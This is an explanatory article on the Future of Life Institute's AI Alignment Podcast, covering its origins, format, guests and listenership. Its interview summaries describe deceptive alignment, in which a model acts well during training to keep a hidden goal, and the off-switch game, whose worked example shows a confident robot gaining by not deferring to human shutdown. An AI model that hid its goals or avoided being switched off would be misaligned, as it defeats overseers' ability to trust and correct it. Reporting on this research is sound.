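# The AI Alignment Podcast: Lucas Perry's interview series at the Future of Life Institute

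## What was the AI Alignment Podcast, and why did FLI start it?

The AI Alignment Podcast was a series of long interviews about how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people want, or ought to want. Lucas Perry hosted it for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The first episode came out in April 2018, and FLI's podcast page counts 29 episodes from 2018 to 2020. The series is easy to confuse with FLI's separate general podcast, because Perry later hosted that too and the two shared an audio feed (the list of episodes that podcast apps read).

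The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. According to its feed description, it works on AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change through grants, education and advocacy. "AI safety is always our top priority," FLI's staff wrote in the *2018 Annual Report* (2019). In 2018, FLI gave $2 million to ten research teams working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can do.

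Perry came to the subject from philosophy, with a focus on ethics. In the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019), he said he was a project manager and had been there about four years. He handled day-to-day operations, reviewed grant applications, and had some part in most of what FLI put out. His job also covered nuclear weapons. *FLI December, 2018 Newsletter* (Revathi Kumar, 2019) lists a talk he gave in January 2018 on how people and institutions could pull their money out of companies that make them.

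Ariel Conn, then the host of the general podcast, illustrated the alignment problem with a self-driving car in the Future of Life Institute's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018). A passenger asks the car to go to the airport as fast as possible. The passenger may not mind a little speeding but doesn't want the car to kill anyone on the way, and assumes this is too obvious to mention. A car that followed the request literally would drive as fast as it physically could, even though the passenger meant for it to drive at roughly the speed limit.

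Perry, a guest on that episode, defined value alignment (FLI's usual term at the time) as bringing an AI system's goals, actions, intentions and decisions into line with what humans think is good. He also included settling what "beneficial" means and building the social and political conditions in which people could do the technical work properly. The other guest, Meia Chita-Tegmark, a social psychologist and one of FLI's founders, noted that one could define it more narrowly, as getting a machine to adopt your own goals, which would make alignment mostly an engineering job. Perry built the series on his broader definition, which gives philosophers and political scientists as much to do as engineers.

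### What FLI already had

Conn had released a podcast every month since July 2016. Kumar (2018), in *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter*, described it as covering all of FLI's major concerns: AI and autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change.

The first half of 2018 gives a fair idea of the podcast's mix of topics. According to the podcast directory PodM8, Conn's January episode was about the AI breakthroughs of 2017, February's was the one on value alignment, and March's was about AI accidents and misuse. April's covered the odds of nuclear war, May's North Korea and Iran, and June's how to bring the public into the discussion of AI. AI was the topic in four of the six months, but only February's episode was about alignment in its own right, and both its guests worked for FLI.

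### The Long Beach workshop

Much of that February conversation was about a meeting Perry and Chita-Tegmark had organised in Long Beach, California, on 9 and 10 December 2017, in partnership with the Berggruen Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. In the announcement, *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop*, Perry (2017) complained that the discussion of value alignment so far had been mainly among technical AI researchers. They had concentrated on inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring what someone wants from how they behave, and on other ways of teaching values to machines.

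He argued that even if they succeeded within a few years, someone would still have to decide whose values the machines should learn and whose preferences count when a society combines its preferences. Someone would also have to decide how to proceed while people remain unsure which moral views are right, or whether there are moral facts at all.

The programme's three sessions covered near-term ethical problems such as bias and autonomous vehicles, the values a superintelligence should have, and who gets to choose them. Each session opened with a few very short talks, followed by a group discussion. The speakers included the AI researcher Francesca Rossi, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the psychologist Joshua Greene. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student from Berkeley, spoke on the ethics of AI systems that manipulate people, and four months later he was the first guest on the AI Alignment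 Podcast.

The two organisers came away struck by how far apart the fields were. Perry told Conn that the participants could not agree even on the minimal conditions under which it would be safe to deploy AGI. Chita-Tegmark remembered a roboticist who asked the "ethics people" simply to say what to implement, while the ethicists wanted the engineers to explain what ethical problems they thought they faced. These are the organisers' recollections of their own event, and they were likely to notice such moments because they had set out to show that the disciplines needed each other. The roboticist's request was still awkward for everybody, because it assumed an agreed answer that ethicists don't have.

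Within two weeks of the workshop, in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017), a year-end episode with the whole team, Perry said he would like to see FLI and other organisations pursue questions in value alignment "more vigorously". Chita-Tegmark thought they had only scratched the surface, and wanted people from different disciplines to get past their own jargon and do research together.

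### Why engineers were not enough

In the February episode, Perry split the alignment problem into three parts: the technical problem of building a system that does what its makers intend, the ethical problem of deciding what they should intend, and the problem of governance. The last arises because the companies and countries involved have reasons to hurry.

His argument for the ethical part is roughly that intelligence is the ability to model the world and act to steer it towards some possible futures and away from others. Intelligence doesn't determine which futures to steer towards. A more capable system is better at reaching whatever end it has, so the choice of end matters more as capability grows, and some of the reachable futures contain no people. He thus connected alignment to FLI's central worry, existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic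 loss of humanity's potential.

When Conn asked whether anyone could ever solve the alignment problem, Perry answered that it depends on whether there are moral facts. In his view, if some things are good regardless of what anyone prefers, alignment has a goal that could in principle be reached; otherwise it is a process without an end. He saw no such barrier on the technical or governance side. Engineers may not need to wait for an answer, though. Conn's passenger can get to the airport safely without anybody settling the foundations of ethics, and Chita-Tegmark made a similar point when she said that, whether or not the problem has an end, there is a lot to do before anyone reaches it.

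Her case for psychology bears more directly on the engineering. She said technical researchers tend to reply that the AI will just learn our preferences, an idea she found intriguing but doubted would be easy. She asked whether people have access to their own preferences or whether much of this goes on below awareness, whether they can convey their preferences accurately, and how they choose when two conflict. Even people who know what they value often fail to act on it. A method that infers values from behaviour will run into all of these problems, which psychologists have long studied. Hadfield-Menell, from the engineering side, conceded in the first episode that it is not fair to assume people are perfectly rational.

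On governance, Perry thought that being first to AGI would bring such an advantage that developers might drop obvious and necessary safety work in favour of raw power. He called this probably one of the biggest risks of failure. If he was right, developers could fail to use a complete technical solution even if one existed.

Chita-Tegmark also said these conversations weren't already happening because universities and funding agencies work discipline by discipline. She and a friend had tried to count the interdisciplinary courses worldwide on AI's effects on society, and had found five or six. Their count was informal and surely too low.

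### The map

By then FLI had drawn the same three-part division in the *FLI Value Alignment Research Landscape*, an interactive tree that opens in a web browser, with branches for technical research, ethics and governance. Readers can hover over a node to see a definition, or over an orange line to see how two topics connect. Perry introduced the landscape at Long Beach. He hoped that an ethicist could use it to learn what inverse reinforcement learning is, and a machine learning researcher to learn what metaethics is (the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true).

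The value alignment map grew out of an older, narrower map of technical safety research, which Perry's colleague Richard Mallah had presented at FLI's conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The introduction to the older map, *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*, describes a synthesis of papers on AI, machine learning and safety. The introduction to the value alignment map has nearly the same passage but adds "ethics" and "governance" to the list.

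Perry credited Mallah and Jessica Cussins, FLI's AI policy specialist, with helping him make the wider version. In *Updates on FLI's Value Alignment Map*, a LessWrong question thread, a volunteer who had worked on a planned successor recalled that Mallah wrote most of the text in 2017. The volunteer stopped work in April 2021, and as far as they could tell, the plans had failed. FLI called the map "preliminary" when it launched the podcast, and the map seems to have remained preliminary.

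### The launch

FLI announced the series on the page for its first episode, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). The series would explore the alignment problem "across a large variety of domains", because the problem is interdisciplinary by nature. Perry would interview technical and non-technical researchers in fields including machine learning, AI safety, governance, coordination, ethics, philosophy and psychology. The page also linked to the map for readers who wanted to explore these fields themselves.

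The seven fields fit the map closely. Machine learning and AI safety belong to its technical branch, governance and coordination to its governance branch, and the other three to ethics, where Perry had also put moral psychology. The series could be seen as a spoken version of the map, though FLI never described it that way.

In his spoken introduction, Perry added that the aim was eventually to create value-aligned AI, but that the meaning of "value-aligned" was itself "an open question that is part of the conversation". Leaving the question open was sensible, because a room full of specialists at Long Beach had been unable to settle it, and it gave Perry more to ask philosophers.

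He opened with "Welcome back to the Future of Life Institute Podcast", which fits how FLI distributed the series. Conn's subscribers received the new episode automatically in the same feed as hers, where "AIAP" at the start of the title distinguished it.

The exact launch date is slightly uncertain. FLI's page for the episode is dated 4 April 2018, while the podcast app Metacast's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018) gives 25 April, as does PodM8. The three-week gap is unusual, since the dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Our content* for Conn's five episodes from February to June differ from the feed dates by three days at most. Kumar (2018), in *FLI March, 2018 Newsletter*, promoted Conn's latest episode on 4 April but did not mention a new series. Subscribers were first notified on 4 May, when Kumar (2018), in *FLI April,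 2018 Newsletter*, presented the Hadfield-Menell interview as the one "to kick off our new podcast series on AI value alignment". Most likely the audio reached listeners on 25 April and the earlier date marks a draft or an error. The difference matters little, since FLI's own later summaries say only April.

### Why a separate series?

FLI said that alignment involves many fields, that the discussion had been too technical, and that people from other disciplines needed to join it. These reasons explain the podcast's subject and choice of guests, but not why FLI started a separate series when Conn could have given alignment more of her monthly episodes. FLI does not appear to have published a reason for that. Its newsletters and its annual report for 2018 repeat the list of fields from the launch page and list the new series next to Conn's podcast without comment. In December 2019, Perry said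 he had wanted to broaden the discussion, which doesn't explain the separate series either.

The rest is inference, though some of it is fairly safe. Conn had twelve episodes a year to cover four large areas of risk. Interviewing people from seven fields about one of those areas would have filled her schedule, and nuclear weapons were prominent in the news that spring. A second series was also easy to start, because FLI already had a feed, an audience and staff who knew how to edit a podcast.

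Perry's own interest was probably an important reason for starting the podcast. He had co-organised the workshop and worked on the map, and had said publicly that FLI should do more on the subject. It is less clear that the podcast found its guests through the workshop. Hadfield-Menell had spoken there, but the next two people Perry interviewed, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, are not listed as speakers on its programme.

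The series does not seem to have been planned far in advance either. When Conn asked in the February episode what should follow the workshop, Perry said he had no "concrete or specific ideas", but he hoped for formal mechanisms to coordinate work between disciplines, and for researchers in each field to identify the problems they could not solve without the others. Chita-Tegmark wanted new funding, new courses, more public education, and "simply having these conversations". Neither mentioned a podcast, though the first episode was released eight weeks later.

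## How was an episode made, and how technical was it?

Each episode had its own page on FLI's website, and the layout stayed much the same throughout. The first episode's page has a few paragraphs introducing the series and the guest, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, followed by a list of seven topics, links to four of his papers, and a transcript. FLI had started adding timestamps by November 2019. The page for a July 2020 interview has 17, along with a list of works the guest mentioned.

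The conversations also followed a pattern. Perry read out a summary of the guest's career, asked how they had come to the subject, went through their work, and ended by asking how listeners could follow that work or get involved. Hadfield-Menell advised listeners to learn to do good AI research first and not worry too much about whether the topic was safety.

The first episode runs 85 minutes, according to the Future of Life Institute's listing on Metacast. Hadfield-Menell returned in January 2019 for a 52-minute conversation, according to Metacast's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Beneficial AGI 2019)* (2019). My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Future of Life Institute Podcast* gives exact times for later episodes. The eleven episodes of the series between November 2019 and September 2020 range from 58 minutes, with Jan Leike of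 the AI company DeepMind, to 141 minutes, with the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, and their median length is 102 minutes. From April 2020 on, every episode lasted at least 90 minutes, and the four from July to September ran between 97 and 115 minutes.

### Recording and editing

Ian Rusconi edited and produced both Future of Life Institute podcasts, and described the job in the institute's year-end episode for 2019. Because nobody recorded in a proper studio, he first had to repair the sound. He removed noise, clicks and as much echo as he could, and restored passages where someone had recorded too loudly. He said some of this overlapped with forensic audio work.

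Then he cut the breathing, lip-smacking, pauses and filler words. This could sometimes halve the length of the conversation before he had removed any of its content. He might then cut digressions, even interesting ones, if they didn't serve the main discussion. Listeners can't see body language, and he wanted to keep only what they needed to follow the conversation.

Cutting half of a recording was probably an extreme case. At that rate the first interview would have taken nearly three hours to record, yet Perry told Hadfield-Menell late in the conversation that they were "about at the end of the hour". Still, an episode may leave out part of what the guest said, which matters to anyone using it as a source.

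Perry recorded the January 2019 interview in person at an FLI conference in Puerto Rico. His remark about this at the start of the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Beneficial AGI 2019)* (2019) suggests that he held the first interview remotely.

### The first interview

Perry began the technical part of the first interview by asking what inverse reinforcement learning is. He understood it as an empirical approach to descriptive ethics, a way to give a clear account of what someone prefers and values at a given time. Hadfield-Menell accepted this as one description, but he thinks of the technique as a way of modelling behaviour. Any learning method needs some assumption to generalize from the cases it has seen to new ones, and inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is pursuing a goal.

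Suppose a machine watches someone take the same road to work every day. If it only copies behaviour, it has no behaviour to copy when the road is closed, but if it has inferred that the person wants to get to work, it can look for another road. Perry defines the technique as a way to discover people's values, while Hadfield-Menell defines it as a modelling assumption that often helps and may be wrong.

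Hadfield-Menell then went through all four papers in one long answer. The usual mathematics of AI takes the objective as given, and he thought this had kept the field from seeing how hard it is to get the objective right. In his alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, only the person knows the objective. The robot has to work it out from what the person does, and the person may be trying to teach it.

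Another paper, *Inverse Reward Design*, applies this idea to designers' mistakes. A designer who thinks only of grass, gravel and gold will write a reward that covers those three. When the robot reaches other terrain, it should treat the reward as unreliable there.

Perry first interrupted to ask Hadfield-Menell to "unpack" Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the objective. Perry gave the example of a school that optimises for test scores but doesn't end up with more intelligent pupils. Hadfield-Menell agreed and added that the scores had been informative before anyone optimised for them.

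Hadfield-Menell also had to explain Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Word that kept offering to help and always went away when told to. He used it as an example of a system too obedient to be useful. His other example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users of the message board 4chan deliberately radicalised. Perry didn't remember Tay at first. Hadfield-Menell in turn stopped Perry at the word "agential".

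One of the better moments needed no technical knowledge. Hadfield-Menell described a chess player whose AI partner gives bad suggestions nine times out of ten. Most people would say that the system isn't aligned with the player. But suppose the program is searching for a win on the player's behalf, always finds one if it lies within ten steps, and usually runs out of computing power before finding any. When Hadfield-Menell explained this before mentioning the bad suggestions, people almost always called the program aligned but stupid. He took this to mean that researchers don't yet know quite what they are aiming for.

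Perry's questions became more philosophical as the interview went on. He asked where metaethics fits in, and whether machines should match human morality or go beyond it. Hadfield-Menell replied that the theory has no particular place for metaethics, and that a machine would have to learn it from people who had thought about it. He was more interested in "mundane" ethics, the things nearly everyone agrees are not okay. He apologised for having little to say about how machines might help people improve their moral views. These answers were looser than the ones about his papers.

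### When a robot should let itself be switched off

The most technical result in the interview comes from *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper by Hadfield-Menell, his adviser Stuart Russell and two colleagues. Hadfield-Menell explained its conclusions to Perry in words. Three years later, he described the game itself on the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), hosted by Berkeley doctoral student Daniel Filan.

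A robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to a person, who either lets it go ahead or turns the robot off. The robot is uncertain whether the action is good for the person. Real machines don't usually offer people this choice, but the researchers wanted to know when a machine that could get around human oversight would have a reason not to.

To illustrate with numbers that come from neither interview, suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers, a perfectly rational person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the highest of the three.

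Deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other two options, because it keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell told Perry that this solves the problem in theory, but that a small amount of human irrationality breaks the guarantee.

If the robot is more confident, with a 0.95 probability that its action is good and 0.05 that it is bad, and the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, acting is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If the robot defers, the person allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, which is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4, so the robot now does better by not asking.

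| Chance that the action is good | Person's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

In this example, the robot goes ahead alone only if it is highly confident and the person makes mistakes. At 0.95 confidence, it does so once the person errs more than about 9.5% of the time.

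The practical worry is that a robot grows more confident as it learns about people, so it can start out open to correction and later lose its reason to accept it. Hadfield-Menell said that a follow-up paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?*, had looked at this. If the robot starts by wrongly assuming that people care about only a few things, it becomes overconfident and disobeys too often. He thought this was a strong argument for an off switch, even though obedience in theory lowers the value a robot can deliver, because designers will almost always have left out something that people care about.

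### The Hubinger interview

Perry warned listeners that the July 2020 episode, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, was "a bit jargony", and said he had no background in computer science. Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. He came to discuss his survey of eleven proposals for building safe AI and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper he had written with several colleagues.

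Hubinger divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that would have good results if a system pursued it. Inner alignment means making sure the trained system does pursue it. He gave the example of a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then tested on bigger mazes with the arrow somewhere else. The model might get lost, find the exit, or navigate expertly to the arrow. The last result is the dangerous one, because the model's skill has carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal has not.

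Perry tried to repeat this in his own words, after comparing his knowledge of machine learning to something held together with string and rusty nails. He said that the model is trying to minimise its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Hubinger corrected him, because this was the assumption he wanted people to drop. Training selects models that score well, but you can't tell from a good score what a model is trying to do. Perry suggested that the model was at least "supposed to" minimise the loss, and Hubinger questioned that too. A few exchanges later, Perry correctly said that the model could be after something else in the maze that merely correlates with a low loss.

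His summary of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, was rougher. He described nudging the network in various directions and checking whether the loss went down. Hubinger called this a good intuition, but the actual method calculates which direction will lower the loss instead of finding it by trial and error.

The longest part of the episode, about 26 minutes, was on how inner alignment fails. Hubinger was most worried about what he calls deceptive alignment. Suppose a model has learned the goal of reaching green arrows and also knows that it is in training. Training would change that goal if the model headed for the arrow now, so it has a reason to head for the exit, keep its goal, and go after arrows once its makers have released it. Its makers could then learn very little from its good behaviour during training.

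He illustrated this with an analogy from his colleague Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people who live by the Bible. Jesus qualifies because he wants the same things as God, and Martin Luther because he studies the Bible in order to obey it. Blaise Pascal behaves well because he expects to go to heaven for it. There is only one Jesus, but people with many different goals could reason like Pascal. By the same argument, training would find deceptive models more easily than honest ones, since almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well during training.

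Perry kept asking why the model would care about preserving its current goal. It was a good question, because standard reinforcement learning selects a model for its reward within a single episode, meaning one run of the task, so it isn't obvious why a model would plan beyond that. Hubinger answered that a model that has learned to value going through blue doors will probably also value the blue doors in other episodes once it finds out about them. Even if it didn't, he thought training might lead it to do so, because deceptive models score well. He acknowledged that all of this was speculation. Perry offered the analogy of a farmer who looks after his pigs until the day he kills them. Hubinger liked it as an intuition but pointed out that it doesn't show how likely such behavior is in machine learning.

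Perry's questions were more specialised here than in 2018. He had once asked a guest to explain Goodhart's law, but now he brought it up and defined it himself. He spent much of the interview testing the steps of one argument. When he asked whether moral philosophy and governance were relevant, Hubinger said that most of the philosophical problems weren't a high priority for him.

But much of this depended on the guest. The next month Perry interviewed the philosopher Peter Railton, and according to the timestamps in My Podcast Data, about 45 minutes of that episode covered Railton's views on metaethics and his discussions with another philosopher, Derek Parfit. Hadfield-Menell's second interview had also opened with a long discussion of how scientists arrive at their theories. At one point he agreed with Perry, then added, "I'm not totally sure I understood that."

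### The same guest on AXRP

Filan's 2021 AXRP interview with Hadfield-Menell is a useful comparison because it covers much of the same work. The two men shared an adviser and had been discussing these ideas for years. Filan asked where a robot's initial guesses about human goals should come from, and whether it is realistic to assume that people know their own goals from the start. He also asked why the person in the model, if able to type, wouldn't just write the goal down and let the robot do the rest. Hadfield-Menell replied that this could convey a great deal of information but would be brittle, because a robot that decoded the message slightly wrongly might even do the opposite of what the person wanted.

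Filan was also uneasy about a robot that calculates whether to obey, since it might be wrong about what people want. Hadfield-Menell thought that whether a robot should do this depends on how well its designers have identified what matters. A self-driving car perhaps shouldn't wait for a distracted passenger to take over. In less familiar situations he preferred plain obedience, at least for a long initial period.

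The interviews differ most clearly on a claim that Hadfield-Menell later doubted. In 2018 he said, in the middle of that long first answer, that designers should perhaps underestimate how rational people are, and Perry didn't question it. When the question came up with Filan, Hadfield-Menell wondered aloud whether he had it backwards. After Filan prompted him, he leaned towards the opposite view, and they left listeners to check the paper.

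The example above shows why it is confusing. A confident robot that wrongly assumes the person is perfect will defer, because it expects 9.5 from deferring and 8.5 from acting. The person stays in control, but the true expected result is 7.4. Whether the mistake is good depends on how much control is worth and how justified the robot's confidence is.

### What the transcripts were good for

A reader could search the transcript of a two-hour conversation for one term, check a guest's exact words, and quote them. FLI's transcripts seem fairly close to the spoken conversation, since they keep false starts and many uses of "I mean" and "I guess". Either Rusconi left many of these in, or the transcribers worked from a less edited recording.

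The transcribers clearly didn't know the field, though. In the first interview, "reward function" became "word function", and in the second, Markov decision processes (the standard mathematical model of decisions over time) became "markup decision processes". A reader who knows the field can easily correct these, but a newcomer might think they are real terms. AXRP's transcript handles one unclear passage better, by marking it as inaudible and giving the time.

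The Hubinger transcript also went up on a discussion forum for alignment researchers. One reader there quoted a passage they thought Hubinger had explained well, and listed three transcription errors. One of the errors reversed his warning against imagining that everything about evolution carries over to machine learning. The Future of Life Institute's page has the correct wording in all three places.

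The same reader was puzzled by a later exchange. Perry asked whether AI companies would assess how competitive the safety proposals were and then pass the results to powerful decision-makers in governance, who would settle the strategy. Hubinger answered, "Yeah, that's right." When the reader asked about this, Hubinger explained that he had misheard and thought Perry was asking whether governance researchers should think about competitiveness.

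## Whom was it for, and what did it cover?

Perry wanted the series to reach both specialists and outsiders. In the Future of Life Institute's year-end episode for 2019, he described his work on it as broadening the discussion of alignment among "technical experts and persons interested in the issue". He tried to bring in people from many disciplines who could "inform the AI alignment problem". By then he had also taken over the main podcast, where he covered a wider range of subjects.

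Rusconi said in the same episode that FLI's podcasts did a "tightrope act" between a popular audience and specialists. He admired how Perry and Conn went into specific technical details but still got their guests to explain the jargon. He thought they did this without talking down to ordinary listeners or boring the experts. He was praising colleagues on their own programme, though. Perry's warning about jargon in the Hubinger episode also shows that Perry didn't expect every interview to suit everybody.

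*Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Perry's first interview with Shah, illustrates the balance they wanted. Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of new research. He had been working on a form of inverse reinforcement learning that accounts for people's biases. If a graduate student plans badly and misses a deadline, a machine that assumes people are rational might infer that graduate students like to miss deadlines. Shah mentioned an impossibility result that rules out a general solution, and was moving on when Perry asked what the result was.

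It is difficult to infer what a person wants from their behaviour because behaviour also depends on how well they pursue it, which is unknown too. If Shah picks an apple over an orange, he may like apples and be good at choosing, or he may like oranges and always choose the opposite of what he wants. In general, someone who always picks the best option under a reward R behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option under −R. More observation can't distinguish them, so the machine needs a further assumption about how people make decisions. Shah had tried assuming that people are often close to rational and plan in similar ways on similar tasks. This worked somewhat better in simplified settings, but he didn't think the results were great.

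A newcomer could follow the example with apples, though a specialist may have known the theorem already. Perry then summed up the argument in his own words, and Shah added a qualification. Perry's question about applying the method to all life on Earth over evolutionary time worked less well, and Shah replied that he wasn't "super sure what exactly you're proposing here".

### The guests

Half of the 22 episodes from January 2019 onwards were about technical research, going by the titles in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* and its list of Perry's posts. A few of the others could fit more than one category.

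| Main subject | Episodes | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 11 | Hadfield-Menell, El Mhamdi, Irving, Shah (three episodes, one with Shlegeris), Armstrong, Russell, Leike, Hubinger, Critch |
| Policy | 4 | Leung, Ding, Moës and Brown, Scharre |
| Mind, consciousness and identity | 3 | Greene, Johnson and Gómez Emilsson, Pearce and Gómez Emilsson |
| Moral philosophy | 2 | Railton, Gabriel |
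| Mixed | 2 | Wallach (ethics and governance), Pinker and Russell (the benefits and dangers of AI) |

The technical guests worked on quite different things. Geoffrey Irving discussed debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Stuart Armstrong was trying to combine a person's preferences into a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Jan Leike led the agent alignment team at DeepMind, and Kumar (2020), in *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter*, summarised his interview as being about a move from theory to experiment. Leike had written his doctoral thesis on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. At DeepMind he worked on recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on human feedback help people to judge the work of more capable ones.

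The best-known philosophers, Peter Singer and William MacAskill, appeared in 2018. Singer's episode was about becoming a moral realist, someone who thinks moral claims can be true regardless of what anyone believes. In 2020 Perry interviewed Peter Railton on how AI systems might learn morality, and Iason Gabriel on the philosophical questions underlying alignment.

The policy guests included Jade Leung, who was head of research and partnerships at the Center for the Governance of AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's show notes, she studied what leads countries to cooperate or fight over strategically important technologies. Jeffrey Ding discussed China's plans for AI, and Paul Scharre discussed autonomous weapons. Jared Brown, who appeared with Nicolas Moës, was the institute's own adviser on government affairs.

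The psychologist Joshua Greene, who had spoken at Long Beach, discussed human cognition and the nature of intelligence. Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson talked about consciousness and qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Gómez Emilsson returned in January 2020 with the philosopher David Pearce to discuss personal identity.

### Shah's overviews

Perry tried hardest to serve both audiences in the two-part overview of April 2019. In *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, Shah said the only overviews of the whole field were this podcast and a talk he had given at the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference. He began with the organisations and warned that anything he said about those other than CHAI would probably be somewhat wrong.

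He associated CHAI with the question of how to get AI systems to do what people want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought researchers first needed a theory of what intelligence is. The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind mostly wanted to make methods work in complex environments such as Atari games, while CHAI tended to use very simple ones. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had "no coherent direction", so he described its researchers one by one.

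Shah then sorted the work by approach, because people at different organisations often worked on the same thing. Some wanted a system that tries to help its user, even if it sometimes buys apples by mistake when the user wanted oranges. Others only wanted to rule out catastrophes, which may be easier because far more kinds of behaviour avoid catastrophe than match exactly what people want.

A newcomer could follow most of this through the examples. To explain why a small failure rate matters, Shah imagined a system that does the right thing 99.9% of the time but makes a million decisions, so it makes 1,000 mistakes. To illustrate interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, he described an image classifier that researchers had draw barbells. It drew muscular arms attached to them, because the barbells in its training pictures always had someone lifting them.

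Perry also asked what someone entering the field should do. Shah recommended reading widely before trying to do research. He had read for about 20 hours a week for his first six months, on top of his other research. He guessed that between 1% and 10% of people in the field did anything similar, and thought the right share might be about 20%. FLI's page for the episode links to several of the papers he recommended.

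Other parts were more useful to people who already knew the field. Eric Drexler had recently argued, in a report of more than 200 pages, that AI's future would consist of many narrow services rather than one general agent. Shah thought that a single system trained on everything usually does better than separate modules. He expected Drexler to answer that this holds for narrow tasks but not for sufficiently complicated ones, where people divide up the work. Shah countered that people divide up work because their brains are limited, and that an AI system with much more computing power wouldn't have to.

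Shah also pointed out gaps in the research that someone looking for a problem could have worked on. Verification means proving that a system has some property, and researchers mostly looked for faster ways to check a property that somebody had already defined. Shah didn't know how anyone would write a formal definition of "never does anything catastrophic", even with unlimited computing power to check it.

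*An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* is harder than the first part, and Perry began it by telling people who had missed the first part to go back to it. Shah opened with embedded agency, MIRI's name for the problems that arise because an agent is part of the world it reasons about. A program can hold a complete model of tic-tac-toe, but not of a world that contains the program, because the model would have to contain itself.

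Shah also used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory in which a near-perfect predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Perry asked what this had to do with being embedded. Shah explained that the predictor is part of the agent's environment and may be running a copy of the agent, so the agent can't treat its environment as independent of how it makes decisions.

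A year later Perry invited Shah back with Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, to discuss what had changed. The Future of Life Institute's feed lists fourteen topics for the episode, including the traditional arguments for AI risk, timelines for AGI and information hazards. Soon after Shah began, Perry stopped him to ask both guests what AI alignment is, calling it "a really simple question". Shah said it meant building a system that is trying to do what you want, even if it makes mistakes. Shlegeris wanted ways to build powerful systems that people could reliably apply to valuable tasks.

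The discussion soon became more specialised. Some early writing on AI risk had relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that anyone whose choices follow a few reasonable rules acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Shah objected that this puts no limit on behaviour, since a robot that only twitches is maximising a utility function that ranks twitching highest. Shlegeris agreed about the theorem but complained that Shah was making the early arguments sound worse than they were. Both thought the spirit of those arguments was right. Afterwards, Perry recorded an extra passage to clarify what Shah had meant by "tool AI".

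Hearing two guests disagree helps a researcher see which step of an argument each rejects, but it is harder for a beginner, who has to learn the argument and the objections together. Perry still kept inviting Shah back. When Shah later appeared on the Future of Life Institute's main podcast, Perry introduced him as a long-time friend of the show who always gave "excellent overviews".

### How many people listened?

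Perry said in December 2019 that the Singer interview was the most popular episode of the series so far, followed closely by Johnson and Gómez Emilsson's episode on consciousness and Shah's overview. Kumar's December newsletter listed the consciousness episode and the first part of Shah's overview as the most popular of 2019. The two rankings are consistent because Singer's episode came out in October 2018.

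Neither Perry nor Kumar gave any numbers. When Perry spoke, the Singer episode had been out for 14 months, compared with about eight for Shah's first part and seven for the consciousness episode, so it had had much longer to gain listeners. Singer was also already famous. The consciousness episode's success is more surprising, because it was the newest of the three and its guests were much less well known.

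The only total for listens comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* (2021), in which Perry reported growth of 23% in 2020 and about 300,000 listens. If both figures refer to listens per calendar year, the 2019 total was about 244,000. The figures probably cover both podcasts, because Perry had just mentioned both and the guests he listed next included Yuval Noah Harari, who had appeared on the main one. The AI Alignment Podcast's share of the total therefore can't be determined.

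He didn't say what counts as a listen either. It could be a download, or someone playing just five minutes of an hour-and-a-half episode. But the figure presumably excludes people who only read the transcripts.

### Reception

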